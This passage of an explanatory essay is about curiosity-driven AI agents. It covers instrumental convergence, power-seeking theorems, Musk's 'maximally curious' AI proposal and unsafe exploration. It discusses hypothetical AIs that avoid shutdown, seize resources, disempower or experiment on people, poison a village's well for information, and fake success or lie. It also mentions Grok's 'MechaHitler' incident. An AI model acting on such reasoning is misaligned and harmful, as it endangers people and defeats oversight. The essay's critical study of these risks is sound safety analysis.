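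That limits how much information the agent can gain, but not the resources it will use to gain it. If a planet full of computers would raise its chance of finding the answer from 50% to 51%, the expected gain is about 0.005 bits. An agent that values only information would still fill the planet with computers, though anyone with another use for the planet would consider the gain far too small.

An agent trying to answer a single question stops needing resources once it has the answer, if it ever gets one. A program that tries every proof in order of length will stop only if a proof exists. An agent working on a question that its methods cannot settle may go on searching, and a larger computer will always let it search further. A designer can avoid this by including a limit in the goal, such as "work on this for a week with these computers", provided the agent gains nothing by getting around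 the limit.

An agent might also want to keep knowing the answer, not just to find it. It would then still need resources after finding the proof, to make backup copies and protect those copies.

### Becoming ever more certain

Even a modest goal can lead to endless checking. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each test helps much less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

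The same thing can happen with a proof. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10% chance that its proof contains a mistake. Each check is independent, always passes a correct proof, and misses a mistake one time in ten. The table shows what happens if every check passes.

| Checks passed | Chance of a mistake | Uncertainty left | Expected gain from another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.39 bits |
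| 1 | 1.1% | 0.087 bits | 0.075 bits |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.012 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 3 | 0.011% | 0.0016 bits | 0.0014 bits |

The expected gains cannot total more than the 0.47 bits of uncertainty the agent started with, but none is zero, so the agent always has a reason to check again. But if each check carries a penalty of 0.01 bits, the agent stops after the third.

The mathematicians who checked the real proof stopped once the remaining doubt was too small to be worth more of their time. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several proof checkers then accepted it, including two that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" a day after the release. An agent that wanted as much certainty as possible could have gone on to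 look for hardware faults or question the foundations of set theory.

They also wanted to understand the proof. Torres points out that the checks establish the theorem without explaining the proof, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Trying to understand why a theorem is true may have no clear end, unlike checking whether it is true.

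### Learning everything about a limited subject

A goal can cover many facts and still be finite. If an agent wants to know the contents of 1,000 sealed boxes, each equally likely to be full or empty, it can learn at most 1,000 bits. It will probably open the easy boxes first. If the last box is at the bottom of the sea, the agent still has a reason to build a submarine to learn that one bit, but it has no further use for the submarine after opening the box.

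But a subject that looks small, such as a coin's exact bias, can contain an unlimited amount of information. Progress slows so much that an agent that had already tossed the coin a million times would need about a trillion tosses to learn ten more bits. Extra computers would hardly help, because computation can't replace the tosses, so this agent would mainly want time and a way to stop the coin from wearing out.

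The amount to learn can also grow because the subject changes. The weather over one town produces new facts every day, so an agent whose goal is to know all of them never finishes.

Limiting what an agent is curious about doesn't limit where it looks for resources. Bostrom considers a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small region of space. It would still have reasons to collect matter from far beyond that region, which it could use to build defences around the region or computers to plan how best to use it. An agent that wants to know everything about one lake could likewise want computers on another continent.

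### Learning without limit

The entropy bound may not limit an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about everything. The bound is finite only if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, and an agent that considers infinitely many possible worlds can start with infinite entropy. An agent could also calculate digits of π forever, even if it understood the world perfectly. In either case the agent has to store what it learns, so when its memory is full it must find more memory or discard something.

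Bostrom expects resources to become much easier to acquire as technology improves. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself using materials it finds on the way, launching one could be enough to start colonizing much of the reachable universe, so even small benefits would justify the launch.

Discounting future rewards does not necessarily make such an agent stop seeking resources either. If it gives almost no weight today to what it might learn from a probe launched in 100 million years, it gives just as little weight to the resources the launch would use. So if the launch would be worthwhile at that time, it is also worth including in today's plan. The expansion of the universe would eventually put further matter out of the agent's reach, but it would not change the agent's goal.

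Bostrom's conclusion depends on the agent's situation. If resources are hard to acquire, or other powerful agents already control them, trying to get more may not be worthwhile. The argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals.

### From useful means to actual pursuit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this kind of argument runs together three different claims:

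- Some things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue those things.
- They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it, because most agents care about more than one thing. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but would not rob a bank even if there were no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law also matter. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires an agent that is willing to disempower humans to get what it wants. A small flaw in its goals isn't enough, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone wouldn't make it willing to disempower humans.

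The philosopher Thorstad doubts that training will produce flaws on the necessary scale. As an example, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence about how a system would behave, since it is only one model's answer to a question. The model also brought in aims that the question had told it to leave out, so its answer does not show what a system with only one aim would do.

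The bank-robber comparison fails for an agent that wants only knowledge, because such an agent has no concern for fairness to hold it back. But the comparison raises doubts about where such an agent would come from. Training an agent with a curiosity bonus does not guarantee that it will want knowledge, let alone that it will want nothing else.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that agents with most goals would seek power. The best-known result is in a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They define the power of a state s as

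Power(s) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is the discount factor. The average is over the reward functions that the agent might have.

Suppose the reward for each state could be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward for that state. An agent that can move freely among three states in a room can settle in the best one. The highest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so that is the agent's power.

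Turner and colleagues' theorems do not depend on this particular distribution. They start with any set of rewards and cover every way of shuffling them among the states. If four different rewards are assigned, one each, to the shutdown state and the room's three states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements. In the other three quarters, a patient agent does better by staying on.

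Thorstad raises three objections to using this as an argument for catastrophe. The first is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. "Power" in the theorems means being able to achieve whatever the agent wants, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Counting states can also give absurd results. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states and the agent can move freely among them, its power in the example above rises to 99/100, and most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. By this reasoning, designers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could reply that an intelligent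 agent would see that all these states are much the same. But if so, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents would choose, and the original argument relies on that number too.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own rewards, not on shuffled ones. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make that person a robber, and adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more arrangements that favour crime. That doesn't mean the person could easily have become a criminal, because upbringing doesn't assign values by shuffling them, and neither does training.

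Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár partly address this in their 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and show that, under some simplifying assumptions, an agent that learns one of these goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Thorstad's objection still applies, but now to their assumptions about which of these goals the agent learns.

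### Random desires and what promotes them

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests the argument by asking what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow finds that such an agent leans towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. Gallow does not find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three tendencies the agent does have support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

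As Thorstad explains, wanting to keep options open need not lead to taking over. Disempowering people might close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also want to have options later without wanting to maximize the chance of keeping them. Both philosophers conclude that nobody can predict dangerous power-seeking without assuming more about what the agent wants.

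In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Nathaniel Sharadin examines what it means for resources to "promote" a goal. On one view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than it would be otherwise. On another, it promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the agent wants. Sharadin argues that neither view supports the frightening conclusions of instrumental convergence arguments. Whether an action meets the first definition depends on what it is compared with. Seizing a laboratory improves an agent's chance of answering a question compared with doing nothing, but may not improve it compared with asking the owners for help.

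A pure knowledge goal avoids some of these objections. We know what the agent wants, so we don't need to shuffle its rewards or choose its desires at random. It can expect to gain information by staying on as long as there is something left to learn, and it gains none if it is shut down. It would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, since counting sheep teaches it nothing more once it understands how the place works. An agent that plans with expected information gain also doesn't need a theory of promotion. It calculates the expected gain from seizing the laboratory and from asking for help, and chooses the option with the higher value.

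This is a strong reason to think such an agent would want to survive and have access to resources. But it might not take them by force, because conflict uses up resources and people who run laboratories may be more useful as partners. Bostrom accepts that cooperation could be the agent's best policy in some situations, but warns that it would last only until the agent expected to achieve more without it.

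### A scientist without goals

Another response is to build a system that models the world but has no goals, as Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts account for uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues intend the system to help human scientists and to act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating whether the agents' proposed actions would be dangerous.

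If developers reward such a system only for explaining data that people have already recorded, it gains nothing by influencing the world, since no answer can change those data. If they also reward it for predicting the results of experiments it recommended, it could learn to recommend experiments with predictable results.

But science needs new data, and somebody has to decide which experiments to run. A system without goals can help by calculating how much information each experiment is likely to provide. These scores are predictions, and the system can calculate them without wanting any of the experiments to be run.

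If a person reads the scores and picks an experiment, the goal remains the person's. But if a program automatically runs whichever experiment scores highest, the combined system seeks information, even though its world model only makes predictions, because the rule for choosing experiments gives it that goal.

How strongly such a system would seek resources depends on how far ahead it plans. If it scores one short experiment at a time, it gives no value to buying a telescope, because the purchase reveals nothing about the sky. A system that scores plans with many steps would value the purchase for what the telescope will show later. Looking only one step ahead removes much of the reason to collect resources, but it also rules out discoveries that need long preparation. A designer could easily undo this restriction by accident, for example by counting "build a telescope and look through it"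 as a single experiment.

The scores also count only information. Suppose one experiment is expected to provide 3.0 bits and needs a laboratory for a week, while another is expected to provide 3.1 bits and needs a country's entire electricity supply for a year. A program that always runs the experiment with the highest score will choose the second. Its designers could subtract penalties for using electricity and harming people, but the system would then be safe only if they had thought of everything important to penalize and set each penalty high enough.

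## Whether a maximally curious machine would preserve humanity

Elon Musk has proposed that an AI's curiosity could protect people. In July 2023, soon after launching the AI company xAI, he argued that the safest AI would be "maximally curious" because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined.

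### The case for curiosity

An AI that wants to understand the universe needs things to observe, and people behave in more complicated ways than anything else within its reach. If it wiped them out, it would lose part of what it was trying to understand. In remarks quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), Musk also argues that this goal avoids the question of "whose morality" to program into an AI. He adds that a system taught to be good also learns how to be bad, and might flip to being bad instead. Alexander replies that there is little evidence of such flips, and that a curious AI could equally flip into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

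Musk gave a fuller version in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that an AI can't understand the universe if it doesn't exist, so it should want intelligence to spread, and that it should be curious about where humanity will go. Eliminating people, he said, would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". He is right that the AI would gain little if it could collect the rest of the Sun's light, since the Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of it.

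When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk proposed "debuggers" that trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the network. He also expects future training to test an AI's designs against the laws of physics, which would keep the AI from faking success. But such tests provide an extrinsic reward for designs that work, and Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people.

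The company's safety framework, xAI (2026), gives its mission as understanding the universe through "maximally truth-seeking and helpful AI". The safeguards it lists against loss of control are human oversight that can scale with the models, training against deception and flattery, and tests of agents in closed environments. These are ordinary safety methods, and none would make a system curious. The 2025 version also set a low standard for honesty. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, it accepted any model that was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

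### Scientists and fruit flies

Alexander first objects that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous even if xAI could build one. He argues that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or want half of humanity to suffer so that it could compare the two halves.

The AI's interest in humans might also fade. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to crueller experiments once they knew. Or the AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then study simulations that need few resources instead of the rest of us.

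Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. They make this argument in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for information gain and is 99% sure that a healthy person will still be healthy tomorrow if it leaves them alone. It can gain 0.08 bits on average by checking. If it gives them a drug that it thinks is equally likely to cure or kill people like them, it can gain up to 1 bit. Giving the drug therefore offers more reward, and the difference would be just as large if both outcomes were harmless.

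Musk's comparison with rocks is also an easy test for people to pass. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that an AI maximizing interestingness would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy. If it disliked identical robots, it could build varied ones.

### What each reward would make of people

"Curiosity" could mean any of the rewards described so far, and they would lead an agent to treat people very differently. The table shows the case where the agent already predicts people as well as it ever will.

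| Reward | Reward from watching people | What could earn the agent more |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error or surprisal | Continues, because people stay partly unpredictable | Static |
| Novelty | Fades as people become familiar | New places, or static |
| Learning progress | Falls to zero | Any subject it can still learn |
| Compression progress | Falls to zero | Encrypted files whose keys it later reveals |
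| Information about fixed laws | Falls to zero | Laws it has not yet learned |
| Information about changing states | Continues | Static, if its details count as states |
| Empowerment | Depends on how well it can steer them | Machines that always obey |

Measuring curiosity by surprisal gives Musk's argument very little support. A good model might need about 1 bit per letter to encode what people write, while letters drawn at random from the alphabet carry 4.7 bits each. An agent rewarded for surprising text would then get more reward by replacing human writers with a random number generator.

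Empowerment has a different problem, which is that it rewards the agent for having people it can control. A person who follows a yes-or-no instruction nine times in ten gives the agent 0.53 bits, the same as the unreliable lamp switch, while one who always obeys gives it a full bit. The agent therefore has a reason to make people more obedient.

Apart from empowerment, which rewards control, the rewards that would keep an agent interested in people indefinitely can also be earned from random noise. Rewards that exclude noise run out once the agent has nothing left to learn. Musk's argument works best if the agent always has more to learn about people.

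### People as irreplaceable data

Suppose an agent wants as much information as possible over a very long future. It could use the Earth's matter to build a telescope that would provide 20 bits. But it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will later come up with questions only living people can answer, and that those answers would provide 100 bits. Keeping people alive is then worth 50 bits on average, so it should leave them alone. It can still build the telescope later, but it can't undo the destruction of humanity.

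The standard that Viteri and colleagues use to compare explorers supports this reasoning. An agent that watches people before building the telescope can learn everything the hasty agent does, plus what it learns from people. The standard allows extra time, so waiting is better if the telescope would reveal the same things later. This is only a reason to postpone the destruction. But if people keep producing things worth knowing, the agent could have a reason to postpone it forever, and it could build telescopes from other matter in the meantime.

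This is also a partial answer to Alexander's point about simulations. An ideal Bayesian agent learns nothing from a simulation it wrote itself, just as it learns nothing from a photograph it planted. An agent with limited computing power can use a simulation to work out the consequences of what it knows, but it has to observe real people to find out where its model of them is wrong. Simulations can fully replace real people only once the agent has almost nothing left to learn from observing them.

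How many people the agent would keep depends on what it is rewarded for learning. Suppose it is rewarded for learning how common some yes-or-no trait is, and starts with no knowledge of the answer. As with the coin of unknown bias, the first 1,000 people would give it about 4.4 bits, and all 8 billion only about 15.8, so a small sample would be enough for most purposes. If it is instead rewarded for learning whether each individual has the trait, 8 billion people could provide up to 8 billion bits. An agent curious about individuals therefore has a much stronger reason to keep everyone than one curious about human nature.

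The machine also has to be patient. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, a bit it will learn in 1,000 years is worth about 0.00004 bits today, so humanity's distant future hardly counts.

Even a patient agent would not necessarily treat people well. The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that an agent can learn what people do when left alone only by leaving some of them alone. But it would have many other questions, and it could keep some people in a reserve while experimenting on everyone else. In October 2026 Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would support humanity in order to see what humanity becomes, according to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*. He also said that a superintelligence would probably not care about humans, and might leave them alone much as people leave chimpanzees in their habitat. That comparison is little more reassuring,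 because people protect chimpanzees partly out of concern for the animals, which an agent that values only curiosity would lack.

The argument for preserving humanity as a source of irreplaceable data is sound but limited. It gives a patient agent a reason not to exterminate people as long as it can still learn more from them than from whatever would replace them, but it does not establish any right to be left alone.

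### Getting curiosity and not something close to it

Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. If xAI rewards a system for behaviour that looks curious, the system may go on to discover lost Mayan cities and send probes to the moons of Neptune, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour. Its goal might, for example, be certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could achieve this by emptying the solar system. If it were curious only about things that already exist, it might stop people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated.

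Mowshowitz raises a similar problem with Musk's question about where humanity will go, which is easiest to answer if it goes nowhere. Suppose an agent thinks people are equally likely to settle Mars or not, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If it kills everyone, it knows the answer. Whether it earns anything depends on a detail of the reward:

- If the reward compares the agent's final uncertainty with its uncertainty before it chose what to do, killing everyone earns 1 bit.
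- If the reward counts only what the agent learns from observations after choosing, killing everyone earns nothing, because it already knew what the result would be.

A careful designer would use the second version. But if the agent cannot affect the answers during training, both versions give it the same reward on average. Its behaviour then wouldn't reveal which goal it had learned until it had the power to force the answers.

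Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that training an AI to seek truth is not a way to make it care about truth. They cite a 2025 incident in which xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that a developer can ask for truth-seeking and get something else. It is weaker evidence about curiosity rewards, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions, not rewarded it for learning.

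Alexander acknowledges that the problem affects any goal a developer tries to instil, but he thinks curiosity is a particularly bad choice because some of the goals closest to it involve vivisection. Developers would also find it harder to practise instilling curiosity than obedience. Companies can already test whether an AI follows orders, because customers pay for AIs that do, whereas a maximally curious AI might prefer studying insects to doing office work.

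### Curiosity as one value among several

Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but thinks it "can't be the whole alignment strategy". A system could also value people's welfare, or obey a rule against harming them.

Suppose an agent could gain 60 bits by using up the Earth, and its designers have set a penalty of 50 bits for ending humanity. The penalty alone would not stop it. If the agent also expects to learn 40 bits from people in the future, the total loss from ending humanity would be 90 bits, so it leaves them alone. But once it has learned those 40 bits, using up the Earth becomes worthwhile again. A designer who wants lasting protection has to set a penalty that exceeds the gain by itself, or forbid the project outright.

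Alexander would start by making an AI obedient. Its owner could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, whereas an AI that is curious above all else has no reason to stop. Musk told Patel that people will not be able to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, so its values have to be right. If he is right about control, mistakes in those values will be much harder to fix later, so relying on a goal as poorly defined as curiosity is riskier.

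Musk's own plans include values besides curiosity. He told Patel he would remind Grok to "expand human consciousness". In a December 2026 interview with *Tablet* magazine's podcast, translated in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said people should try to instil freedom of action, thought and speech in AI. He also praised a proposal he had heard years earlier, that an AI should maximize humanity's total freedom of action as long as people don't harm one another.

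That proposal resembles Heitzig and Potham's objective, which is based on people's power to attain their goals, and it would protect people even after they had become boring. It also requires somebody to decide what counts as harm and how to weigh one person's freedom against another's. Musk said in the same interview that these values are far from universal, so whoever builds them in still has to choose whose morality to use.

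## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that destroys what it is studying cannot restore it. Most theories of learning leave out such mistakes because they assume that an agent can recover from any error given enough time.

### Why ergodicity removes danger

The usual form of this assumption is ergodicity. In reinforcement learning, an environment is ergodic if an agent can get from any state to any other by choosing suitable actions. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) also gives a stricter definition, under which the agent must end up moving within a single group of states whatever fixed policy it follows.

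In an ergodic environment, an agent can always recover from a mistake, and it loses only the reward it misses on the way back. It can therefore try everything and make up the loss later. Many video games are close to ergodic, since a player who dies starts again.

Baumann and colleagues show what goes wrong without the assumption. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns an average of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on the first trip, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and by the 23rd trip the safe route has the higher expected total.

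*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result in this problem, because the agent can only find out by making a choice it can't take back.

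### Becoming optimal in the long run

Since no agent can promise to avoid every trap, theorists have looked for a weaker promise. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up:

V*(h) − V(h) → 0 as the history h grows.

V(h) is the discounted future reward the agent can expect after the history h, on a scale from 0 to 1. V*(h) is what the best possible policy could expect after the same history. In the strong version, the gap between the two must shrink to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a program could calculate. In the weak version, only the average gap over the agent's lifetime must shrink to zero.

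Asymptotic optimality is a weak guarantee because it compares the agent with the best policy starting from the same history. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) points out that an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets no reward afterwards still counts as asymptotically optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

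Asymptotic optimality also requires the agent to keep exploring forever. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that the second action gives 0 forever, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.59, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it, so a reward-maximizing Bayesian agent explores. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action gives 0 forever rises to 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the second action again, even if that action would give 1 from step 500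 on.

Giving up is reasonable given what this agent believes, but it breaks the promise. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking forever.

### Curiosity killed the cat

Cohen and colleagues prove that endless checking carries a risk. If an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently unreachable. This includes the agent's own destruction.

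The theorem relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the real world leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Without it, the agent might reach a state so good that it had nothing to gain from exploring further. (Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents already known would keep trying everything even then.)

The main step in the proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. If it keeps passing a red button, for example, it cannot stop after pressing it seven times.

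1. There is a computable world exactly like the real one, except that the eighth press brings maximal reward forever.
2. The agent never makes an eighth press, so it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way.
3. In the imaginary world, the best policy is to press the button, which has a value of 1 every time the agent passes it. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin.
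4. The gap therefore never closes in the imaginary world, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there.

The same reasoning applies to any sequence of actions that a program could specify, starting from any recognizable situation that recurs. If one of these sequences has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this upper limit is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

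The agent can escape this only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". They concede that a chess program unable to destroy itself isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would be, because almost any power to act includes the power to harm oneself. They note that mental hospitals have to treat even pens as dangerous. Still, the term is broader than it sounds, because it also covers an agent behind perfectly reliable guardrails.

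The theorem also doesn't specify when the destruction will happen. It covers an infinite lifetime, so an agent could run for a very long time first. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, but it can expect to explore only about 14 times in its first million steps. The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because opportunities for the event may continue as long as they become rare enough.

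### Exploring in proportion to what there is to learn

Two of the agents covered by the theorem decide when to explore by calculating expected information gain. They otherwise maximize ordinary reward, so for them curiosity is a means of finding better policies.

BayesExp explores in bursts. Whenever the information it expects from a burst exceeds a threshold, it stops pursuing reward and acts like a knowledge-seeking agent until the burst ends. The threshold falls over time and the bursts get longer. This makes BayesExp weakly asymptotically optimal.

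Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the strongly asymptotically optimal agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to gain as much information as possible. The probability of taking the next step of an expedition is

min{1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × (expected information gain)},

where η sets the strength of curiosity. The more there is to learn, the more likely Inq is to go and look, up to a limit that is lower for longer expeditions.

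Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so entropy limits the total information it can gain. If it kept a fixed chance of going on informative expeditions, it would eventually exceed that limit. Its exploration probability must therefore fall to zero, and by then it has little left to learn from any expedition. It can then predict the results of its options accurately and choose well among them.

The guarantee is far from practical. Inq does not commit itself to an expedition in advance, so to complete a ten-step expedition it must choose to continue ten times, with a probability of at most 1/1,100 each time. The proof relies on the chance of finishing, which is at most about 4 in 10³¹. The approximate version tested in experiments was more useful. In a 20 × 20 grid without traps, it did about as well as BayesExp and better than Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one of its hypotheses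 at random and acts for a while as if it were true.

Orseau and colleagues proved that a pure knowledge-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, but Inq is doomed because it doesn't look as far ahead. The value of an m-step expedition includes only the information from those m steps. On a one-step expedition, entering a square that is equally likely to be safe or a trap is worth 1 bit, which leaves out everything the agent could have learned afterwards.

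### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. When there is something to learn, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert or an older system people already trust, and watches what happens. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs.

The probability of handing over control is

β = Σ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, ηG(m, k) / m},

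where the sum runs over every length m and every k from 0 to m − 1. G(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. It includes information about the mentor's habits as well as about the world. If mentoring offers a steady v bits per step, the sum reduces to β = ηv, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.1, Mentee hands over 10% of the time when it expects 1 bit per step, and 0.1% of the time when it expects 0.01 bits.

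Cohen and colleagues prove two things about Mentee, assuming that it doesn't become ever more farsighted:

- The probability of handing over control falls to zero.
- In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and it may do better.

The agent was tested in a 10 × 10 grid, using the simulations from *AIXIjs*. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave 1 point with a probability of 0.75. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap, which gave −30 points at every step forever, so one step in a trap cancelled out about 40 steps at a dispenser. An agent crossing five unknown squares blindly would avoid every trap about a third of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

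Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. It handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison favours Mentee, because only Mentee had a mentor with knowledge of the traps. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn to outperform a cautious and rather aimless mentor.

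The guarantees are narrower than they may seem. The safety guarantee covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as its mentor. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen. Matching the mentor "from the same position" is also of little use if Mentee has already got itself into a position where nobody could do well.

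Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but acts independently, so the comparison counts the losses from any early mistake that ruins the agent's prospects. Their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that both its average shortfall and its rate of asking fall to zero, provided that what it learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Progress can be extremely slow, though. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many steps if situations differ in two dimensions, and about 4 million times as many if they differ in ten.

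### Whether real agents need to try everything

The obvious objection to the theorem is that nobody needs an agent that succeeds in every computable world. A commenter on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online post about the result, points out that these worlds include ones where the laws of physics change tomorrow. People know this won't happen, so they can do well without exploring so exhaustively.

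The post's author, who worked on the paper with Marcus Hutter, largely accepts this but replies that more realistic kinds of uncertainty force the same choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The paper mentions that one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

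The objection does limit how far the theorem applies to real systems. The proof depends on a possible world in which the eighth press of the button leads to paradise, and an agent that rules out such worlds has no need to keep pressing. The theorem shows that designers should not ask for a guarantee of success in every computable world. No AI system in use has that guarantee, so the theorem doesn't imply that curious systems will destroy themselves.

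But narrowing the range of worlds an agent considers possible does not make exploration safe. The agents in the grid considered only four possibilities for each square (nothing, a wall, a dispenser or a trap), and they still fell into traps. To stay safe, an agent has to know something about where the dangers are before it reaches them.

Another reader suggests aiming instead for Bayes-optimality, maximizing expected reward given the agent's prior. Such an agent can decide that a risk isn't worth taking. The author replies that how much it explores then depends entirely on the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* makes this precise with a "dogmatic" prior, which makes an agent nearly certain that any departure from a given policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent follows that policy, however poor, as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so, and therefore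 never learns that its belief is wrong.

Cohen and colleagues put their view bluntly: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." They think someone trustworthy should explore on the agent's behalf. They compare this to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, meaning that the child can recover from most mistakes, so a child who is learning might break an arm but not a neck.

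### Harm to the explorer and harm to others

In the grid, the explorer's mistakes could harm only the explorer. A curious agent can also do permanent damage to others, and avoiding traps does not protect against that.

Suppose a knowledge-seeking agent expects to learn 100 bits over the rest of its life. It would refuse an experiment that revealed 3 bits but permanently burned out its sensors, because it would then learn only those 3 bits. Another experiment would reveal 3 bits by poisoning a village's well, without affecting the agent's instruments or its later studies. This raises its expected total to 103 bits, so it goes ahead. The agent can still go everywhere it could before, so the poisoned well is not a trap for it. If its model of the world leaves out the villagers, the world may even look ergodic to it.

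The agent has a reason to spare something only while it can still learn from it, as in the argument for preserving humanity.

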